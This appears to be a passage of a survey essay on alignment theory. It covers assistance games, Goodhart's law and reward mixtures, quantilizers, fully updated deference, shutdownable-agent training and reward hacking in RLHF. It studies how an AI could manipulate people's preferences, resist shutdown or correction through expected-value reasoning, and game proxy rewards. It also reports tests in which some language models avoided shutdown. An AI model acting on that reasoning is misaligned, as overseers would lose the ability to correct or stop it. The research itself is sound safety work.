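Without such assumptions, a robot may also have an incentive to change the person. Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 10. The robot could instead manipulate them into wanting something easy to provide, which would be worth 5 by their original preferences and 1,000 by the new ones. If the robot assigns a 1% probability to the new preferences being the real ones, manipulation has an expected value of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95, which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument for disobedience, since a robot that serves an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take control away from them.

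### People without a single reward function

Assistance games assume that the person knows their own reward function. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* objects that real people do not, and gives the example of someone who may refuse heroin if asked beforehand but ask for more once they have had it. If the robot has to treat both answers as the choices of a person who knows what they want, it may conclude that heroin is good for them as long as they receive it before anyone asks. If the robot instead assumes that people never really want what they come to like later, it can't justify persuading someone to try strawberries. To treat the two cases differently, the robot needs assumptions about which influences on a person are legitimate.

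Rohin Shah, who co-authored the choice-set experiments, defends the narrower claim in the comments that a system that plays an assistance game optimally will not manipulate its own learning process, as judged by the prior it started with. He agrees that the prior and the update rule can still lead to bad behaviour, and that assuming that people are rational while considering every possible reward function would probably be unsafe. He also says that assistance games do not come close to addressing how people's preferences change.

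Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that there may be no true reward function to find. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality are often *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale can measure them. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale. If Berlin is right, no reward function can represent a person's values completely. A robot with a prior over reward functions assumes that one of them does, however unsure it is which, so it gives the truth a probability of zero.

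The usual reply is to keep several objectives and allow some options to be incomparable, as Benavoli and colleagues do. Spizzirri accepts that this represents values better but says it only postpones the problem, because when the system acts, it still has to weight the objectives, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and it cannot ask about everything. He does not think people's preferences about how to settle such conflicts would help either, because those preferences can conflict in the same way.

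People face the same difficulty, though. Someone who has to choose between liberty and equality weighs them and then picks one or asks for advice, and we do not usually conclude that they have no values. The objection seems strongest against the kind of robot that Benavoli and colleagues warn about, which treats a torn person's reversals as mistakes and stops deferring. If it also estimated beta, it would merely conclude that the person is unreliable.

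Defenders can also answer that the system should keep updating as people's values and circumstances change. Spizzirri agrees that this is the right direction and regards Russell's uncertain machines as a real improvement on systems with fixed goals. He still objects that these machines can revise their beliefs about the reward function but not the assumption that values take the form of a reward function. He wants systems that can revise that assumption too, but leaves open whether anyone can build them.

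## Whether a mixture of objectives withstands strong optimisation

Even when the candidate reward functions describe people fairly well, their mean is a single function, and a powerful optimiser may find the places where it is wrong. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it strongly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure:

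- *Regressional*: picking the option with the highest score also picks out errors that happened to raise the score.
- *Extremal*: extreme scores occur in unusual circumstances, where the ordinary relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: intervening on the measure breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims exploits the measure, for instance by breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

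### The case for stating the uncertainty

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that the problem disappears if a machine accounts properly for everything its designers are unsure about. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid loses 1 point per turn until it reaches a flag, and runs over a baby on the way. With a penalty of 100 for running over babies, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases. If the designers added a penalty for vases, the robot would crush the next thing they had forgotten.

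Armstrong's robot instead treats the rule about babies as one example of what people value. From other examples, it estimates that one unfamiliar object in six is valuable, and that crushing a valuable one loses 10 points. Its best route takes nine turns and crushes two unfamiliar objects, for an average score of −9 − 2 × 10/6, or about −12.3. The robot can also correct for human overconfidence. Suppose people first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, although in hindsight they value one in three. A robot that notices this pattern can adopt the one-in-three estimate straight away, and will then risk crushing only one object.

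This robot still plans by mean reward, so its uncertainty helps only by giving it a better average. Armstrong concedes that people may also be uncertain in ways that the machine's model cannot represent.

He later worked out a case in which knowing about errors makes no difference. Suppose the true reward is the proxy reward plus an unknown error, and every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite. Each pair of opposite errors then cancels:

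0.5 × (proxy + error) + 0.5 × (proxy − error) = proxy

However large the errors may be, the machine maximises the proxy just as it would if it trusted the proxy completely.

### What breaks the symmetry

An error in the reward and its opposite are often not equally plausible. Suppose a factory owner wants nails but rewards a machine for straight pieces of metal. The error, meaning the true reward minus the specified one, is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. If the error were reversed, the true reward would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which no factory owner wants.

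People who worry about Goodhart's law know that their proxy is imperfect, but they also expect the true reward to be hard to optimise and all-out pursuit of the proxy to turn out worse than some ordinary policy. Suppose the ordinary policy is worth 0, and the plan that maximises the proxy scores 10, with an error of 20 that is equally likely in either direction. The plan is worth either 30 or −10, for an average of 10. If the designers are sure that pursuing the proxy this hard does harm, the machine can rule out 30, and the average drops to −10. However, this knowledge concerns only one plan, and another extreme plan may still have a high average.

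Diminishing returns make a machine spread its effort across objectives. Suppose it has 100 units of effort to divide between friendship and fun, and assigns a probability of 0.6 that only friendship matters and 0.4 that only fun does. If reward is proportional to effort, the machine puts everything into friendship. If reward rises with the square root of effort, it gives friendship about 69 units and fun about 31.

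But the returns have to diminish fast enough. Suppose a robot earns reward in a left-hand square under one candidate and in a right-hand square under another, and its reward per turn falls to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns in a square. In theory, it keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever the candidates' probabilities. But if it is 99% sure that the left-hand square is the one that earns reward, it stays there for more than 10^42 turns before trying the other.

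A mixture of objectives protects something more strongly when losing it would sharply reduce total value. Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* separates things that add value from things that may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which nothing else has value. Suppose a machine lists 100 things that may be necessary and believes that 10 of them are, but cannot tell which. Destroying any one of them loses, on average, about 10% of the value of everything else. A machine that averages can weigh this loss against the benefits, whereas a worst-case planner would refuse to risk any of the 100 for any benefit. A commenter replied that worst-case reasoning makes sense when an opponent chooses where the danger lies, as with landmines. Armstrong accepts that averaging fails if the machine leaves something necessary off the list or treats it as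 merely valuable, because the machine may then sacrifice it.

He also warns that the machine will favour candidate objectives that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to people wanting to flourish and 0.4 to their wanting a recorded flourishing score to rise. If each unit of effort yields 1 point under the first objective and 3 under the second, effort spent on flourishing is worth 0.6 points per unit on average and effort spent on the score is worth 1.2, so the machine works only on the score. Adding more candidates makes it more likely that one is very easy to satisfy. Rescaling the candidates can remove this advantage but introduces other distortions.

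The machine's choice also depends heavily on which compromises are available. Suppose two candidate reward functions, A and B, have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, and each assigns 1 to a different option and 0 to the other's. Given only those two options, the machine picks A's, with a mean of 0.501. If there is also an option worth 0.7 under A and 0.5 under B, the machine picks that instead, with a mean of 0.60. But an option worth 1.5 under A and −0.1 under B has a mean of 0.70, so the machine would choose it even though it is actively harmful according to B.

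### How a mixture can sacrifice the truth

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that a mixture solves the problem. If strong optimisation makes a nearly correct reward function dangerous, a weighted average of such functions may be dangerous too, because it is also only nearly correct. The average may withstand more optimisation than its parts, but Demski sees no reason to think it withstands optimisation however strong.

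The usual defence is that maximising expected reward is the best anyone can do under uncertainty. Demski replies that this assumes a correct prior, or at least realizability, meaning that one of the candidate reward functions is true. Otherwise, the machine's beliefs may keep oscillating as it gets more evidence. He also wants the machine to be calibrated, meaning that its estimates have no systematic error that someone could correct. Suppose plans that it scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would eventually lower its scores for these plans and prefer ones that score just under 0.99. Bayesian updating does not guarantee this without realizability. Calibration mainly helps with regressional failures. It helps less with extreme plans, because the machine has seen too few of them to learn how wrong its estimates are.

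Demski's most concrete argument applies even when the truth is among the candidates. Let the true reward function have probability 0.3, and suppose the machine can reach two outcomes:

| Outcome | True reward function (0.3) | All other candidates (0.7) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| sacrifices the truth | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| compromise | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The machine chooses the outcome that is worthless under the true reward function. The probabilities it assigns to candidate reward functions determine how much it will give up on one to gain on another, but they do not guarantee that the outcome has some value under every candidate.

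Suppose every candidate reward function scores its best outcome 1 and its worst 0, and let w be the probability of the true one. The outcome that is best for the true reward function has a mean score of at least w, while an outcome that scores 0 on it has a mean of at most 1 − w. A machine that maximises the mean is therefore guaranteed to avoid outcomes that score 0 on the true reward function if w is above one half, but not if w is one half or less. The same reasoning shows that its choice has a true score of at least 2 − 1/w, which is about 0.33 when w is 0.6 and 0.89 when w is 0.9.

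Armstrong answered in the comments that this worst case assumes a true reward function without steep losses. If the sacrifice scores −10 on the true reward function instead of 0, its mean falls to 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, and the machine chooses the compromise. Any score below about −0.17 would be enough. But the loss has to be larger when the true reward function is less probable. At a probability of 0.01, a score of −10 leaves the sacrifice with a mean of 0.89, and the loss would have to exceed 34 before the machine chose the compromise.

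Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary. He hoped to secure it by using an enormous set of candidates and by defining what a person wants as the output of a fixed procedure that adds normative assumptions to observations. Demski preferred methods that work without such a set, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. He found it more promising that plausible candidates must all fit the same data, which should make it hard to score well on most of them while failing completely on one, though he did not think this protection was quite enough.

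Another commenter argued that a machine would ask before doing anything that a plausible candidate reward function scored very low. Demski replied that a machine has limited resources for asking questions, and that the available evidence may not be able to distinguish some candidates. These candidates will mostly give similar scores to familiar plans and different scores to strange ones. Since there are far more strange plans, the plan with the highest mean score may well be strange, even if some candidates score it very low.

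Demski mentioned a rule that never reduces one candidate's score to zero for the sake of the others. It raises each candidate's score to the power of that candidate's probability and multiplies the results. In the table, the sacrifice then gets 0^0.3 × 1^0.7 = 0 and the compromise gets 0.65. However, this protection can be very weak. If the true reward function has a probability of 0.01 and the sacrifice scores 0.01 on it and 1 on the others, the product is about 0.95 and the sacrifice wins again.

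Manheim defended mixtures as a protection against causal failures in particular. If some of the measures in a mixture cause the goal, improving those causes tends to raise the other measures too, whereas manipulating the other measures does not improve the causes. Demski objected that uncertainty alone does not push a machine to satisfy several candidate objectives together. A machine that thinks paperclips and staples are equally likely to be the right objective may make only whichever is more efficient to produce.

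Wei Dai raised a different concern in a comment on Armstrong's original post. A machine that never resolves its uncertainty could waste vast resources on values that nobody holds. Armstrong accepted some waste to avoid a worse failure, and thought this was tolerable because he expected human values to have diminishing returns.

Demski seems right that a broad prior guarantees little by itself. Armstrong's replies identify facts about human values that would make the outcome much better, but only if the designers know those facts and build them into the candidate reward functions.

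### Approximate beliefs about the errors

The *AISC team report*, on a 2023 project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, examines how much depends on the quality of the machine's beliefs. Suppose each action has a proxy score equal to its true value plus an error that averages zero. The highest-scoring action's true value is usually lower than its score, because a positive error probably helped it score highest. A machine with ideal beliefs allows for this by ranking actions by their expected true value given their scores.

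The correction can reverse the ranking. Let the true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The expected true value is then

score / (1 + s²)

An action that scores 2 with s = 0.5 is worth 1.6 on average, while an action that scores 9 with s = 3 is worth 0.9. A machine that uses the correct s for each action picks the first. A machine that uses s = 1 for both calculates average values of 1 and 4.5, so it picks the second.

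The AI Safety Camp team found a similar pattern in examples where the size of the error varied between actions and the machine could not observe this variation. As the score increased, the expected true value rose at first and then fell back towards the average of all actions, so the best action had only a moderately high score. The team concluded that a machine with ideal beliefs avoids regressional Goodhart, but that the problem returns if its beliefs are wrong, because it then maximises an approximation of the ideal average. They doubted that adding beliefs about the errors in its beliefs would help, since these would be approximate too.

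### Errors with heavy tails

The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When a proxy score is the sum of a true value and a heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score usually comes from an extreme error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an optimiser that accepts only options whose proxy score is above a threshold, and assumes that the proxy's error is independent of the true value. If the error has sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average returns to what it was before any optimisation.

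The same difference affects how selective a decision-maker can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that when errors have thick tails, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options. A correlation of 0.9 allows selection of roughly the top half, and 0.99 allows the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-shaped errors and a correlation of 0.99, by contrast, the measure remains informative until the fraction is around two in a hundred billion.

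Independence is a strong assumption, because designers mostly worry about proxies that go wrong in particular circumstances. Kwa and colleagues show how fragile the good result is. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 for the true value and 2 for the error. If they are independent, the expected true value is a fifth of the proxy score, however high the score. Removing the error from every option whose true value is above 1 or below −1 makes the proxy more accurate, but almost all the highest scores then come from options with true values between −1 and 1, because a large error is much more common than a large true value.

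Dependence between errors and true values can also make optimisation harmful instead of merely useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the true value is worst, so stronger optimisation lowers the true value without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a goal that cannot fall below zero, with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be large when the goal is small. Optimising the measure drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail is therefore not enough to predict the effect of optimisation without knowing how errors and true values are related.

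A mean reward can easily have very large errors, because one improbable candidate with huge scores can dominate it. Capping the scores would prevent this, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap makes a system indifferent to real differences beyond it. A cap on losses would also remove the steep penalties that Armstrong relies on to protect improbable candidates.

### Limiting the optimisation itself

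Another approach is to leave the mixture imperfect and optimise it less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected reward and chooses one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups quantilizers with *satisficers*, which take the first action whose value exceeds a threshold.

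A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one in a thousand actions drawn from that distribution sacrifices the true reward function, as in the table above, and that these actions have the highest mean reward. A maximiser always takes one of them, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so 1% of the time.

This bound holds even if the prior is wrong and the true reward function is not among the candidates, but it requires a safe base distribution. A commenter on Demski's post objected that even the best 1% of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless. Demski answered that the base distribution covers actions, such as a robot's motor commands, and that few of these would rearrange the planet.

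Demski likes that greater certainty about the reward function justifies stronger optimisation. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* turns this into a procedure in which the designer estimates how reliable the proxy is and sets the fraction q accordingly. That estimate is hard to make. *MONA* (2025), which presents a training method against reward hacking, notes that designers would struggle to choose the fraction and the base distribution.

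Lowering q can also worsen performance. It amounts to raising the threshold in the analysis by Kwa and colleagues, so with independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, the average true value eventually falls back to that of the base distribution, while the limit on harmful actions keeps loosening. Even with a perfect reward function, a quantilizer needs a very small q to reliably find plans that are very rare in the base distribution. If only one base action in a billion would cure a disease, q would have to be about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a harmful action to become a billion times as likely.

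## What happens to caution once the system has learned all it can

A designer who cannot make the mean reward safe under strong optimisation might still hope to switch the system off when it goes wrong. The off-switch theorems support this hope only while the person knows something about theta that the system cannot learn any other way. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a system that expects to learn this information later. Once such a system has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer, and it may resist shutdown long before then because it expects to reach that point.

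### Five options and a sixth

In Arbital's example, a system gives three candidate reward functions a probability of one third each. It comes to favour the first and starts to optimise it, but then people move towards the off switch. The system believes that people know which candidate is correct and pursue something close to it. It therefore concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two have a probability of one half each. It now has five options:

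- continue with the first candidate;
- switch to the second;
- switch to the third;
- optimise the mean of the second and third;
- shut down and let people pursue what they want.

Let U2 and U3 be the two remaining candidates and m the outcome that is best for their mean. Let v2 and v3 be what people would achieve on their own if the second or the third candidate is correct. Shutting down beats the compromise when

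0.5 × U2(m) + 0.5 × U3(m) < 0.5 × U2(v2) + 0.5 × U3(v3)

Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, each giving 1 to its own best outcome and 0 to the other's, and no compromise averages more than 0.5. People are less capable than the system, but they pursue the right outcome and score 0.7. The system then prefers to shut down, because it can expect at most 0.5 if it acts.

This result holds only if the candidate reward functions conflict and people score fairly well on the correct one. If the candidates were the number of paperclips and the number of staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score higher than anything people would do. A longer list of conflicting candidates makes deference easier to justify. With 1,000 equally likely candidates and no good compromise, the system scores 0.001 on average if it acts alone, so deferring is better as long as people would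 score higher than that.

The sixth option is to avoid the shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible and then optimise whatever the evidence supports:

| Option | Average score, by the system's estimate |
|---|---|
| switch to the second or third candidate | 0.5 |
| compromise | 0.5 |
| shut down | 0.7 |
| stay on, learn, then optimise | 0.95 |

The missing 0.05 accounts for the chance that the system reaches a wrong conclusion. People had the advantage only because they knew which candidate was correct, and the system now expects to know that too. With these scores, it stays on whenever it expects to identify the correct candidate more than 70% of the time. A longer list of candidates gives little protection, since ten reliable yes-or-no answers can pick out one candidate from 1,000.

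### Why expecting to learn matters now

The system does not have to learn anything before it resists. It can already calculate the value of staying on:

sum over possible evidence e of P(e) × [best average score available after seeing e]

The system may not know whether the evidence will favour the second candidate or the third, but in either case it expects to score about 0.95 by acting and 0.7 by shutting down. The value of information, which gave the rug robot a reason to ask its owner, here gives the system a reason to keep running. Arbital argues more generally that if people can predict that a system will end up wanting to act without interference, a sufficiently capable system can too, and will behave as if it had already updated.

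Slow learning can restore some deference. If the system discounts reward by 1% per step and people would start work at once, it shuts down when learning would take at least 31 steps. This protection weakens as systems learn faster.

If engineers try to correct an error in the system's prior, the system evaluates the change using the prior it already has. The corrected prior would lead it to a different final reward function, so it has the same kind of reason to resist the correction as a system with a fixed objective.

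Scott Alexander gives a starker example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). A system is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but does not know which colour that is. When people try to switch it off, they point out that they know the colour and the system does not. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips. The system was uncertain about what people wanted, but it never doubted that they wanted the universe filled with paperclips.

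### Doubt that evidence cannot settle

A designer might try to block the sixth option by making the system believe that no observation can distinguish the remaining candidates. According to Arbital, every way of doing this also removes a condition for deference. The system deferred because it believed that people would act on whichever of the second and third candidates was correct. But if people behave differently in the two cases, the system can learn which candidate is correct by watching them.

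Suppose instead that people would act the same way whichever of the two candidate reward functions was correct. The system then can't learn from their behaviour which one is correct, so it has reason to leave decisions to them only if what they do scores well under both. But if people can find an outcome worth 0.7 under both, a more capable system can probably find a better one and pursue it without them.

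The system's remaining uncertainty about the reward may have no connection to human behaviour. It then gains nothing by deferring to people, because they know nothing relevant. Once it concludes that no observation would change its beliefs, it maximises the mean reward under those beliefs as a fixed objective, however uncertain it remains.

A system can also stop learning while it still has doubt that more evidence could resolve. In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI notes that a system stops exploring when it no longer expects to gather evidence that resolves its remaining doubt, which can happen when it is still far from certain. It also stops when the evidence is not worth the trouble of gathering.

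### Would resisting be a mistake?

The argument so far shows that an uncertain system may resist shutdown, but not that resisting does harm. If the true reward function is among the candidates and the system interprets its evidence correctly, its estimate of 0.95 is fair by the person's own standards, and anyone who switches it off gives up 0.25 by mistake. Defenders of assistance games conclude that the real danger is misspecification, and that fully updated deference adds little to it. Some also consider the demand for permanent deference unreasonable, because a system would have to keep learning from people without ever reaching a conclusion.

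The system may also need people's cooperation to learn. People it has overruled might refuse to answer its questions or try to mislead it, leaving it with an average score of 0.5. If q is the probability that it can still get the evidence, staying on is worth

0.95q + 0.5(1 − q)

which is more than 0.7 only when q is above about 0.44. This is a good reason for a robot that learns mainly by asking its owner to defer. It is a much weaker one for a system that can study a vast record of what people have already said and done.

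Thorstad (2026) emphasises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is itself evidence. It should make the system think catastrophe more likely if it carries on. If a catastrophe scores −10, a probability of 2.3% is enough to make shutting down the better choice. A system that cares about people's preferences may also object to ignoring a request, whatever the consequences. In the example, it would shut down if it counted overruling people as a loss of more than 0.25. Both points depend on what the prior contains, and a system that thinks it can investigate the danger safely first may still prefer to stay on.

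In the same exchange with Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell treats the sixth option as an off-switch game in which the proposed action is to do nothing and keep observing. He argues that the system should ask if it is not certain that people would allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources. If observing is certain to be harmless, he sees no problem. This answers the worry about the observing, but Yudkowsky is concerned about what the system does afterwards, since it protects itself now so that it can act on its conclusions later.

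Russell also objects that Alexander's example needs a prior that rules out everything except a few colours of paperclip. If the system's reward function were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still be much better off than without its help. But strongly optimising a reward function that omits just one attribute in 1,000 can lose far more than 0.1% of the value.

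Critics accept that a perfectly specified learner would be safe. Alexander calls such a system a *sovereign*, meaning one so good that nobody would want to stop it. But specifying such a learner is the hard part, and many researchers study corrigibility because they expect to fail at it. They expect the prior to be wrong, or human behaviour not to determine the reward function even with unlimited data. They want people to be able to correct the system in that case, and uncertainty does not ensure this if the system becomes confident in the wrong answer.

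Russell compares learning human values to writing an algorithm to find the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody can guess. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress, since a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but he sees it as progress towards a sovereign, not towards a system that people can switch off.

One critic of reward uncertainty, a commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, agrees that the uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but finds the objection from fully updated deference unconvincing and rejects the approach for superintelligent systems on other grounds. Even so, if systems are still far from learning all they can, their uncertainty may be a useful temporary safeguard for years, and researchers might replace the current models of human choice with better ones before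 it runs out. Engineers could also let a system learn as much as possible before it has any power to act, then inspect its conclusions.

### Whether the prior contains the truth

Alexander identifies the crux as whether the system could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. This depends first of all on whether the prior contains the truth:

| | System's estimate for staying on | True score for staying on | True score for shutting down |
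|---|---|---|---|
| truth among the candidates | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| truth missing | 0.95 | −10 | 0.7 |

The system makes the same calculation in both rows, so it resists shutdown in both. If people would press the switch in either case, a designer should want the system to resist only when the first row is more than about 98% likely. That row holds only if the human model is correct and the evidence can identify the true candidate. No known prior comes close to justifying such confidence for a powerful system, so Yudkowsky's side seems right about the learners people can build, though Russell's seems right about the ideal one.

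According to Arbital, there is no apparent way to give the system the designer's own doubts. The system would have to believe that if people try to switch it off, its final conclusions will be worse than theirs, even after it has taken their attempt into account. But it will update on any evidence it can represent and then expect its updated reasoning to be sound. The article compares this with a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that whichever of two cities they choose will turn out to be the fatal one. A corrigible system would similarly need to believe that any conclusion it reaches will turn out to be wrong, except the decision to shut down, and it is unclear whether any decision theory can supply such a belief.

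### Shutdown that does not depend on doubt

The alternative is to make the system accept shutdown whatever it believes about theta. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes the system is already trying to optimise a person's reward function, which is itself hard to achieve. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts updates to that goal.

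Nayebi's five ranked utility functions respond to a related impossibility result. No single reward function guarantees corrigibility in environments where an agent can tamper with its reward and some disasters earn a positive reward. The first utility function therefore gives 1 when the agent waits for approval and −1 when it acts without approval or switches itself off.

Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for a task whose reward lies between −1 and 1. The agent loses 20 points if it acts without approval. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on low impact and 2 on the task, a total of 19, so it waits. The calculation does not involve the agent's uncertainty about what people want, so nothing it learns can change the result.

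The drawback is that the agent asks for approval even when it is certain, so it would ask too many questions, like the household robot that asks before touching each cushion. The person also has to judge whether the agent's proposals are good. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. The guarantee of benefit holds only if the person switches the agent off whenever its proposal is worse on average than shutdown.

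Nayebi's theorem for several rounds is more restrictive than it first appears. It requires three safety margins to be larger than

2 × [sum of the weights] × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight counts in proportion to its largest possible reward. One margin can be no larger than the weight on low impact, which is less than a quarter of the sum because three other weights are larger. This forces γ below one ninth, so the agent must value a reward at the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round. It therefore offers almost no assurance for long tasks. Nayebi also acknowledges that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

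Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead tries to remove the agent's interest in how long it runs. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, so it chooses between lengths at random. Its preferences are *incomplete*, because improving a long trajectory never makes the agent prefer it to a short one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent is *neutral*, meaning it never accepts a worse result at each length to change how likely each length is.

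An example comes from a test of language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. A model is drafting a speech and can use some of its time to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the probabilities alone | 60%, scores 4 | 40%, scores 9 | 6.0 |
| make early shutdown less likely | 30%, scores 3 | 70%, scores 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises the average score takes the second option. A neutral model compares 4 with 3 and 9 with 8, and takes the first. Neutrality does not require the model to have good goals or to doubt its goals, so it avoids the central weakness of the off-switch argument.

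To train such agents, researchers run them through a series of rounds in the same environment. The reward in each round is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × [coins collected / most coins available at the chosen length]

Here i is the round number, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant below 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, repeating the first round's choice in the second round multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random.

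*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tried the method on simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then applied it to neural networks in unfamiliar grid worlds. These agents collected an 11% or 18% larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen, Garland and colleagues suggest that random choice reduced overfitting.

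A later version, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, includes the speech-writing test and 499 similar prompts for two small language models. Their training had not included choices between probabilities of shutdown:

| | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

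A model that samples its answers according to their probabilities would still influence its shutdown in about a quarter of cases, even though the second row looks like near-complete success. The models also chose from labelled options, with every probability and score stated, which is far easier than recognising a chance to avoid shutdown during real work.

Thorstad objects that neutrality sacrifices performance. The usefulness measure compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time, so an agent can get a perfect score for collecting a few coins quickly even if it could have run longer and collected many more. Suppose the best short trajectory collects 2 coins and the best long one collects 100. A neutral agent that chooses each half the time averages 51, while an ordinary agent gets 100. With ten equally likely lengths, the loss could approach 90%. Cullen and colleagues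 acknowledge that expected coins would better match the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent trained to maximise them would prefer to run longer and might therefore resist shutdown.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly systems would otherwise resist, and Thorstad considers the evidence weak. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when not instructed to allow it. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to allow shutdown. These tests involved unfinished maths problems, with no catastrophe at stake, and they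 do not show how a system would respond if it were confident that it knew what people wanted.

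## Reward uncertainty in the training of language models

Developers usually train language models on a proxy reward that another model has learned from human choices, and they usually treat this proxy as certain. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single score, r. Its human model is the Boltzmann rule with beta fixed at 1, so the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to maximise

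[average reward] − t × [KL divergence from the original model]

The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their original values, and t sets how much this movement counts against it. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

[original probability] × exp(reward / t)

Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. With t at 0.1, the trained model gives the overrated answer about 148 times as often as the other.

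Researchers often measure over-optimisation by scoring the language model's answers with a second, stronger reward model that stands in for people. Hahami and colleagues describe the typical pattern, in which the first reward model's score keeps rising but the second's stops rising with it. The language model may have learned to flatter users or to write longer answers, both of which the first reward model scores too highly.

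### Ensembles and the errors they share

An early remedy was to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues trace this idea to studies from 2023 and 2024. Coste and colleagues combined an ensemble's scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two methods, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but that their members could fail in the same way. Taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

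When reward models share errors, their disagreement understates how wrong their mean is. Suppose each of five reward models has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and any two of these errors have a correlation of 0.8. The error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.92, but the standard deviation among the models is only 0.45. A penalty based on their disagreement would therefore use less than a quarter of the variance of the actual error. With a thousand models, the error of the mean would still have a standard deviation of 0.89. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, for example, every model learns to score longer answers higher, and the models' disagreement does not reveal this bias.

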